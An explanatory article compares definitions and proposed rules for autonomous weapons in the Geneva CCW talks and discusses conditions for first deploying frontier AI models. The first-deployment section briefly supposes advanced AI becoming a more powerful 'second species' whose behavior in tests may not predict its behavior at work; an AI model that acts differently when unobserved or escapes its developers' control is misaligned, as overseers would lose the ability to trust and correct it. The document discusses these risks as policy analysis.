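# Limits on autonomous weapons and rules for first deploying advanced AI: can states and developers agree?

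## What autonomous weapons and first deployment mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. States agreed on rules for one simple version, the automatic sea mine, in 1907. Software that recognizes a vehicle or a person in a video feed and the cheap drones that carry it are much newer. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

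In a separate debate, AI developers and governments are discussing what must be in place before a much stronger AI system is first deployed. This debate goes back at least to 2023, when leading developers began publishing their own conditions for deploying stronger models. In 2024, a group of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The debate overlaps with the one about autonomous weapons when an armed force adopts a general-purpose AI model. Agreement is difficult in both because rivals would have to limit something useful to them without being able to see easily what the others are doing.

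As of December 2026, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules, though the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a mandate to keep meeting in 2027 and 2028. Talks on first deployment of advanced AI have led to voluntary commitments and proposals from companies and governments, but no treaty that sets the conditions for deployment.

### Two definitions

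The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization in Geneva that promotes the law of war, has pressed states for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, after a person activates them, strike when their sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalized description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors measure heat, movement, shape or radar reflections. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, as the ICRC said in a 2021 statement.

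A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) and the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons whose only autonomous functions are navigating or locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same terms, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 version had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the word "human" had been removed. This changes little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

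The Pentagon and ICRC definitions differ mainly in borderline cases. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities. It also has a category with no ICRC counterpart, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A munition sent against a particular formation can therefore select which tank to hit and still be semi-autonomous under the directive. Under the ICRC's test it would seem to be autonomous, because its user does not know what will trigger the strike.

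| Weapon or software | ICRC | Pentagon (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine that a person or vehicle sets off | Autonomous | Outside the directive |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator watches | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Missile that homes in on a target a person chose | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition sent against one particular tank formation | Probably autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
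| Munition sent to hit any tank of one model within an area | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Software that ranks targets for people to decide on | Outside the definition | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon |

The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The ICRC wants a treaty, and the rules on mines are its best precedent. The Pentagon needs to know which weapons require senior officials' approval.

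Even the American definition leaves room for dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and whether the commander is responsible if they hit something unlawful. Tan would keep the existing categories and specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

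*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a large change, because both current definitions start from the munition. The question is still open in Washington, where a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

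### One drone strike, three ways

Suppose a drone with an explosive charge is flying toward a road where a commander expects enemy tanks.

A person can pick the target by marking a tank on the drone's video feed. The drone then steers itself over the last kilometer, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon would call this drone an autonomous weapon, because only the steering is autonomous. Specialists say that the human is "in the loop".

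The person can instead have a veto. The drone's software classifies a shape as a tank and shows it on the operator's screen with a countdown. If the operator does nothing, the drone strikes. Under both definitions, this is autonomous because force follows without any further human act. The operator's role is usually called being "on the loop". The veto's usefulness depends on how many seconds the countdown allows and what the operator can see.

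An autonomous weapon can also select targets without a person approving each one. The operator marks an area on a map, sets a time limit and launches a drone, which attacks whatever fits the target profile inside that area. People still choose the area, the time limit, the profile and whether to launch. For this reason, the ICRC insists that the decision to attack is always a human one and that the user remains accountable for it. But the user has approved a class of objects in a place without looking at any individual target.

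The same aircraft could fly all three missions with a change of settings, and the Pentagon's directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

As Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition, according to Tan, and American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting. The rival standard, "meaningful human control", which Tan finds just as ambiguous, means roughly that a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of November 18, warned states that they must act now to preserve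 such control.

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically only against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC is worried about the trend toward swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

Targeting support systems propose or rank targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. In the drone example, such a system would search images and intercepted signals before the launch and suggest which road the staff should watch. The ICRC excludes these tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, and formally a person decides on every strike that follows from them. But an officer who approves a long list at a few seconds per item is doing much the same thing as the operator with the countdown.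 Tan notes that in the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not mention autonomous weapons, but it applies to weapons of every technology, and the CCW's parties reaffirmed in 2019 that it applies to autonomous ones. Its duties fall on people. The ICRC takes this to mean that a commander using the drone that finds and attacks targets on its own must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. Three of these duties matter most.

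Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become military only through use. A utility truck is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but a drone searching for trucks of that shape may find one full of fleeing families. People are harder still to tell apart, because a soldier bending to lay down a rifle can look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature.

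Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The attacker has to weigh the two beforehand and include foreseeable knock-on effects, such as the loss of power to a city. A tank on an empty road and the same tank beside a crowded bus match the same target profile, but attacking it may be proportionate only in the first case. States also disagree about whether to weigh the advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts weighing the attack as a whole when several strikes serve one objective, for example when loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defense network. Otherwise each strike has to be justifiable on its own.

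Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking that the target is a military one, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm, giving warning where possible, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The attacker must do what is feasible in the circumstances. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation feature does not fulfil this duty, and a commander may be obliged to use a weapon that lets a person intervene if doing so is feasible and would cause less harm to civilians.

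Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer must be able to predict what the system will do. If machine learning later changes how it selects targets, the ICRC holds that the state must review it again. Each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about what the existing rules imply for autonomous ones, so one state may approve a design that another would reject.

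States have tried to settle those differences in the CCW, a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. New rules on autonomous weapons could take the form of another protocol. The parties first adopted a mandate to discuss the subject in 2013, and a Group of Governmental Experts has carried on the work since 2017. The group's future was on the agenda of a conference of the parties in November 2026. The parties decide by consensus, which helps keep the major military powers involved but lets any single party block a proposal. States that lose patience can negotiate a separate treaty, as a large majority did in 1997 when they judged the CCW's limits on landmines too weak and banned anti-personnel mines.

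### The stages of first deployment

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, summarize intelligence reports and answer medical questions, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. The definition is relative, so a model that meets it this year may not meet it next year. Lawmakers who need a fixed line often use the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than capability but only loosely related to it.

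First deployment is the first time such a system is used for real work rather than tested. The U.S. Department of Defense makes the same distinction for weapons, using "fielding" to mean operational use, not testing, exercises or experiments. First deployment is harder to identify for a frontier model, because the company that built it can start using it for real work internally.

In internal use, the developer's staff work with the model on code and research, perhaps including research on its successor. The public may not know that the model exists. The developer can switch it off at any time, but no one else is in a position to notice if something goes wrong.

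In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small set of outside users, such as security researchers or selected companies, and widens access as it checks the risks. It can still withdraw the model from everyone. In a general release, anyone can use the system. The developer can restrict access later if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), it cannot recall the copies.

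Militaries may use a model before or after its general release, and the developer may lose control over it when they do. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered the new weapons directive also bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). It directs agencies to end contracts with firms that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Pentagon had already begun requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a clash with the AI developer Anthropic (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A developer may therefore be unable to enforce the conditions of a staged release once a military has the model.

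### Why some writers call it first contact

"First contact" means a first meeting between peoples or, in fiction, between humans and aliens. Some writers also use it for the first deployment of a new, more capable AI system, because they think of such a system as a new kind of mind and not only as a product.

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that the shortest argument for worrying about advanced AI is that it would amount to a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. By the same reasoning, chimpanzees would have had reason to be wary of inventing us. Carlsmith acknowledges an obvious gap in the argument, which is that humans get to build the AI. The essay also asks for curiosity and respect toward what may turn out to be a fellow creature, but then tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaskan grizzlies and spent thirteen summers among them before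 one killed and ate him. The story illustrates that goodwill toward another creature does not determine how it will behave.

Critics object that AI systems are not alien. Aliens would have a separate evolutionary history and culture, whereas developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, which should make them think more like humans. Defenders of the comparison reply that people never put most of their thinking into words, and that later training by trial and error can add habits no human has. Carlsmith adds that a system trained to sound human will sound human regardless of how it works internally.

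Critics make a good case that advanced AI is less strange than the comparison with aliens suggests, but this does little to show that it is safe. Some of them acknowledge that a thoroughly human mind could still be murderous. For anyone writing rules, how well a system's behavior in tests predicts its behavior at work matters more than how alien it is. The comparison also plainly fails in one respect, because developers control a first deployment in a way that nobody could control the arrival of aliens. They choose the date, the first users and the first tasks, and they can postpone it.

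## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty include most of the world's governments, the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The leading campaigners no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons could deal with the dangers. In a statement to the expert group in Geneva, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it urged states to adopt a draft that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others.

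UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. In March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal on August 25, warning that machines might soon select people as targets on their own, which would cross a "moral red line". The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that the new appeal stops short of a blanket ban.

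The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants states to move faster. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that one year of negotiation would be enough, that starting matters more than the choice of forum, and that willing states should go ahead if others refuse.

The ICRC thinks rigorous weapons reviews under existing law should already impose many of the limits it wants, but it still asks for a treaty because states read that law differently. Shared rules would also spare developers costly redesigns, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their rivals do, so the ICRC wants the rules in place before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, just as the rules on blinding lasers came before armies depended on them.

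### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the others

This structure is called the two-tier approach. The British advocacy group Article 36 set out an early version in *Target profiles* (2020). The group proposed banning systems that target people, systems that users cannot understand and systems that can change their own conditions for using force. Users would have to understand and take responsibility for all other systems.

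The Geneva group's chair has drafted a text along similar lines. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, called the July version of that draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed adding a ban on weapons that target people and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. The table compares the rules, listed in full in the ICRC's longer position paper, with an earlier version of the chair's draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems).

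| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Chair's draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban them if the user cannot understand, predict and explain how they function and what they will do | Ban their use if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires |
| Weapons that target people | Ban their development and use | No specific ban |
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Only "military objects" |
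| Duration, area and number of strikes | Limit all of them | Limit them so that users can control the effects |
| Surroundings | Only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | A defined perimeter, to reduce harm to civilians |
| Supervision | A person can supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off as far as feasible; otherwise it must destroy or disable itself | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

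The chair's control measures are steps that states "should" take, while the ICRC wants binding duties. By July 2026 the chair had also dropped the restriction to military objects, so the ICRC proposed restoring a version of it.

The clause on unpredictable weapons is the hardest to interpret. The ICRC asks that users know what the sensors measure, how the target profile is defined, and what the weapon is likely to do where they send it, including the errors it is likely to make. It asks for reasonable certainty and says that weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fail to meet this requirement.

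Negotiators would have to decide what "explain" means in the clause. If it means fully accounting for why a neural network classified a particular shape as a tank, which engineers cannot do, the clause would ban almost every weapon that relies on modern image recognition. If measuring how often the network fails and in what conditions is enough, the clause would mainly ban weapons that keep learning after launch. The ICRC leans toward the stricter reading for complex swarms because it doubts that a commander can anticipate their effects from probabilities alone.

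The choice is already disputed in Geneva. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the chair had deleted a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft restored a similar requirement. In September the chair acknowledged that some delegations do not accept these words as agreed legal terms, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

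The proposed ban on targeting people is easier to apply. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the ban on anti-personnel mines, and any other weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC renewed its call for this one prohibition after the November conference, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on December 3.

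The limit on where autonomous weapons can be used may be the most demanding of the restrictions. Read literally, it would keep them out of nearly every inhabited city. The ICRC defends the limit by arguing that armed forces already use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians.

The supervision rule does not require a person to approve each strike. Türkiye still stated for the record that the draft's references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control.

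### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Heyns (2017), a South African law professor and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" for autonomous weapons. The moral argument is that they should not, even if they could do it without ever hitting a civilian.

A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least had the chance to look at that person and hold fire. A weapon that matches people to a target profile reduces them to sensor readings, and nobody considers whether this particular person should die. Heyns suggests that this may violate the right to dignity as well as the right to life. Many people seem to share this intuition, though that doesn't show it is correct. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which opponents' most common reason was that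 such weapons would "cross a moral line".

The best objection is that soldiers already kill people they have neither seen nor considered individually, as when an artillery crew fires at map coordinates. This is harder to answer because the ICRC insists in its legal position that a human always makes the decision to attack, yet warns in its advocacy paper of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines".

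Supporters can reply that the artillery officer picks a place and a moment, usually because of what is there, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves open who will die, where and when. That difference is real, but it is small for a drone that searches one trench for five minutes and large for one that searches a district all day.

The moral argument also doesn't fully fit the proposed rules. They would protect a soldier on foot from autonomous attack but allow a weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside. The crew members have as much dignity as the soldier, and nobody considers them individually either. Supporters can point out that the law already forbids some weapons, such as exploding bullets, only when they are used against people. But they need the legal argument to explain why the rules should protect the soldier and not the tank crew.

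### Judgments that the law leaves to people

A tank remains a military object, but a person's legal status can change in seconds. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because no human can make a legal judgment after that. The user would therefore have to know at activation whether everyone who might later trigger the weapon will still be a lawful target.

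The ICRC's examples show how much a person's protection depends on context. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is still a protected civilian, while someone who takes them to help the other side can lose that protection. The two may look identical on camera. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) cites the view that the body language of surrender also varies with culture, in ways biometric markers would miss. A swarm that cannot recognize surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and the ICRC warns that using one could violate the ancient prohibition on giving "no quarter".

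Opponents answer that human soldiers are bad at these judgments too. They shoot because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A machine has no life to protect, so it could wait until a person raised a weapon, and engineers could test it thousands of times before it was used in battle. If it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious objection, and governments have relied on a version of it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) lists the weapons' potential to comply with the law as one of two main reasons why the United States, Britain and Russia opposed a ban.

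The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence because civilian deaths depend heavily on what commanders choose to attack, and nobody can know how many civilians would have died in the same wars with cruder weapons.

Its point about testing is stronger. In war the enemy jams, hacks and deceives the weapon, which may also interact with other systems in ways nobody foresaw. An error rate measured on a test range may therefore mean little against an opponent who is trying to cause errors. A software flaw can also cause the same mistake in every copy of the weapon, while one soldier's panic need not affect the next unit.

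Comparing autonomous weapons with a frightened soldier is also somewhat unfair. The alternative to an autonomous drone is often the same drone controlled by an operator who is far from danger and can take time to look. The soldier is the relevant comparison mainly when jamming has cut the radio link or there are too few operators.

But if an autonomous weapon did better than remote operators in realistic trials, the duty to take precautions, which the ICRC cites in favor of weapons that allow human intervention, could favor the autonomous one. The ICRC could still argue that the law requires human judgment whatever the error rate, but opponents dispute that reading and no test would settle it. For now the case for the ban is good because the hardest situations, such as a wounded soldier gesturing incoherently, are also very difficult to test realistically. The case would be weaker if realistic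 testing became easier.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. The commander relied on test results that looked sound, the programmers finished their work years earlier and never heard of the operation, and the manufacturer delivered what the contract specified. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove something about that person's state of mind, such as intent. The state may owe compensation, but perhaps no individual committed a crime. Human Rights Watch called this an accountability gap in 2016, and Guterres and Spoljaric warn that responsibility for errors and violations will become harder to establish. Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

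Skeptics see a smaller gap in accountability. The chair's draft already bars transferring responsibility to machines and requires states to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command. Mistakes with ordinary weapons also often end without a conviction, because not every mistake is a crime under the law of war. An autonomous weapon may leave better evidence, since it can record what its sensors detected and when it fired.

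These are fair points, but a log of the weapon's actions does not show what the commander should have foreseen, and a general statement that humans remain responsible does not identify which human. Specific limits would help with both problems. If a treaty required commanders to set a maximum area and duration, restrict the targets and keep the weapon away from civilians, a court could examine the settings and the information available at launch. A commander who sent a drone into a populated town for six hours would have broken the rules before the software selected a target. A strike that went wrong within the limits might still leave nobody guilty, as accidents do today.

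### Cheap mass attack and fast escalation

Remotely piloted drones need trained operators, which limits how many an armed force can use at once. Autonomous weapons loosen that limit, so a small group could launch hundreds of drones against anyone who fits a description without recruiting hundreds of people willing to kill. The ICRC's working paper warns that weapons designed to target people could reach armed groups, criminals and police forces. A United Nations disarmament paper adds that autonomous weapons may lower the barriers to using force, a worry that Guterres and Spoljaric share.

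Escalation is a separate danger. If one side's system misreads a radar signal and fires, and the other side's system fires back automatically, several exchanges could take place before either government understands what started them. This could happen even if each weapon works as its designers intended, because the problem comes from how the two systems react to each other.

Opponents reply that a treaty would restrain only those who obey it, not armed groups that build drones from commercial parts, and that a state facing a mass attack will need automated defenses to survive. The proposed rules largely allow such defenses, since incoming missiles and armed drones are military objects by nature. Supporters can argue that homemade weapons are a smaller threat than those that states produce in large numbers and sell or lose control of. Restrictions on production and transfer would reduce the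 supply of state-made weapons even if they could not eliminate it.

On this point, the Geneva draft has moved away from what supporters need. The December 2025 version included a commitment not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risks of transfer and diversion.

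The proposed rules address escalation least well. Two navies could obey them all, and their automated systems could still fire on each other by mistake. A cap on the number of strikes and a working off switch would slow such an exchange, but governments would probably also need crisis hotlines and agreements about where they operate these systems.

### Three weapons under the proposed rules

A ship's missile defense system uses radar to track fast objects approaching the ship and fires a gun at those whose speed and path match an incoming missile. An operator watches and can stop it, though there may be only seconds to react. The ICRC's rules would generally allow this because missiles are military by nature, the gun's range is short, and the open sea usually contains few civilians. In a harbor or a crowded strait, however, the rule against use where civilians are present, taken literally,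 could forbid the automatic mode just when a sudden attack makes it most useful. Negotiators would probably need to write an exception for self-defense or define "present" narrowly, for instance as being within the gun's line of fire.

An anti-radar loitering munition is a drone that detects the signal of an air-defense radar and dives into the source. A military radar is a permitted target, and the munition can strike only once. The user would still have to limit the area and flight time, and keep a radio link for calling off the attack where feasible. If jamming could break the link, the munition would need a reliable way to disable itself. The user must also consider decoys, because an enemy could put a transmitter that imitates the radar on a civilian truck.

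The rules would allow such a munition over an empty desert but not over a town. Critics could object that this rewards an enemy for parking radars beside apartment blocks. But the rules would prohibit only autonomous attacks there, so the attacker could still hit the radar with a weapon that a person aims at it, provided the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

The ICRC would ban a drone that searches an area marked by its operator and uses image recognition to find and attack people in enemy uniform or carrying rifles. The ban would apply however accurate the drone was, and even on a front line that civilians left long ago, because wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there. It would not cover a drone that follows and strikes one soldier whom an operator has picked out on the screen.

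A scenario exercise by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) drew a similar contrast between a loitering munition for attacking armored vehicles and one for attacking people. A drone built to recognize tanks may need only different software to recognize soldiers, so the proposed ban would depend heavily on which software armed forces load onto drones they are otherwise free to own.

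## The case for relying on existing law and national rules

On the first day of the November conference, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favor of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and only about a dozen against. The opponents include Israel and two major arms producers, the United States and Russia. The United States and Russia were set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. India has also resisted a treaty. The four governments share several arguments but want different things.

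The United States makes the most detailed case and is willing to put rules in writing, but only if they are non-binding. In a working paper submitted on November 4, 2026, it proposed five more years of expert work toward a non-binding instrument.

In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia found no "convincing reasons" for any new limits on autonomous weapons and objected to putting highly automated weapons in a special category. In 2024, it called moving the subject out of the CCW counterproductive. It voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

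Israel told the Secretary-General in 2024 that autonomous weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations. It had abstained in the UN First Committee's 2023 vote on the first of the resolutions on these weapons, while India and Russia voted no, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

India's objections are more about timing and fairness. It considers a treaty premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where an Indian diplomat chaired the expert group in its first two years. Early in the talks, Indian delegates warned against rules that would widen the technology gap between states. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because that treaty lets the states that tested first keep their weapons, and would have reason to dislike a similar deal on autonomy.

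### Whether existing law is enough

In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the United States argued that a weapon never has to make a legal judgment, because the law of armed conflict binds people, not machines. A weapon may determine a fact, such as whether an object matches a target profile, but the commander who relies on it must obey the law. That law does not forbid weapons that select their own targets, and states have used some, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, for decades without legal controversy.

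On this view, states should spell out what the existing rules require of people who use autonomous weapons, and only then ask whether any gaps remain. The United States and six allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea) tried to do this in a 2023 proposal, the Draft Articles. It has two tiers, like the ICRC's proposal, but its top tier of prohibitions is much smaller. States must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. For all other autonomous weapons, users who rely on the software must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they meet this standard depends on how well they expect the software to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is.

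Supporters of a treaty reply that states read existing law differently. For example, the ICRC would ban the drone that searches a marked area for people in enemy uniform, however accurate it was, but the Draft Articles would let a commander use it after a diligent assessment. Both sides say they are applying the same principles, so the claim that existing law is enough is partly a claim about what that law permits.

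The argument from decades of practice also applies to fewer weapons than it seems to. Aegis and Patriot mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, which are easier to tell apart from civilian objects than trucks or people are. Their record is a good reason not to ban air defenses, which few treaty supporters want to do anyway, but it provides little evidence about weapons that search for targets on the ground.

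### Precision and escalation

The United States also argues that restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths. Software can combine data from several sensors to identify objects more accurately. It can pick an aim point and an angle of attack, whereas an older weapon is aimed at the whole target. Better information about where civilians are also lets commanders wait longer before ordering a strike. By this reasoning, if states restrict "smart" weapons, armies will keep using "dumb" ones that do more damage. Russia similarly claims that automation gives its systems adequate selectivity and accuracy in fast-moving combat.

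These are real benefits, but most of them don't require a weapon to choose its own target. A drone can have excellent sensors, steer itself to an exact aim point and warn of civilians nearby while a person still picks what it hits. The two-tier proposals would allow all of this. The American argument is strongest when nobody could pick the target in time, as with a salvo of incoming missiles, or when jamming has cut the link to the operator. The humanitarian argument also depends heavily on how often automated target selection goes wrong in practice.

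The United States also doubts that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. It says that responsible states have deployed them for years without causing escalation, and that the weapons can even calm a crisis. A defense that stops an incoming attack gives leaders time to think, and losing an unmanned aircraft puts less pressure on them to retaliate than losing a pilot. But having no pilot to lose can also encourage risk-taking, because a government may be more willing to send the aircraft in the first place.

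### Definitions that go out of date

States still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and Russia cites this as an obstacle to progress. The United States warns against defining one by "levels" of autonomy or by technical criteria such as the type of algorithm, because advances in the field may make such definitions obsolete. It compares this to writing a law of war that depends on whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. In its view, the law should address how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do.

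This is a good argument against technical definitions, but the leading treaty proposals don't use them. The ICRC and the Pentagon both define autonomous weapons by function, and the Pentagon's basic definition has hardly changed since 2012, so a functional definition could probably last in a treaty too.

The argument is stronger when applied to the detailed rules. Testing methods that suit today's image recognition may not suit whatever replaces it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In its working paper of November 2026, the United States argues for non-binding rules on the same grounds, saying that states can adopt and update them faster than a treaty. Negotiators could meet part of this objection by putting the basic prohibitions in the treaty and the technical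 guidance in an annex that is easier to amend, though the CCW's consensus rule might still make amending the annex difficult.

### Rules that bind only the law-abiding

According to Breaking Defense's (2023) summary of the State Department's position, American officials fear that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that comply with it. The November working paper adds that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, with some rules applying only to the states that ratified it. An army bound by those rules could then face an enemy that is freer to automate.

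But this objection applies to every law of war, including the existing law these governments want to rely on. It also applies to non-binding principles, which an unscrupulous state can ignore with even fewer consequences.

How much the United States would give up by joining a treaty depends on the treaty's terms. The ICRC's rules would prohibit weapons that the Pentagon may want, and forgoing those while Russia kept them would be a real sacrifice. A treaty containing only the Draft Articles would require the United States to give up very little, because it already considers itself bound by the law behind them. The objection therefore doesn't explain why Washington prefers to keep even its own text non-binding. A more likely reason is that it wants to stay free to change its interpretation of the law as the technology develops.

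### China's narrow ban

China has taken a position between the two camps. It announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and said that states should ban the unacceptable ones. These have five features:

- they are lethal;
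- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- they learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

If China's proposed ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover almost nothing that an army would want. A working off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. The ban would not cover the ship's gun, the anti-radar munition or the drone that hunts people in uniform. Existing law already prohibits weapons that kill regardless of target, so in substance China's ban would add about as little to it as the Draft Articles do.

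China's narrow definition leaves it in a more comfortable political position than Russia or the United States. China can support a binding instrument in principle, once it considers the conditions ripe, without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. It abstained in the 2023 vote, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States, not China, as the opponents in November 2026. Treaty supporters could start from the Chinese definition and try to widen it, but a treaty this narrow risks making everything outside it look approved.

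### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States can cite a detailed national policy as evidence that it doesn't need a treaty to behave responsibly. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons but doesn't ban any type of them.

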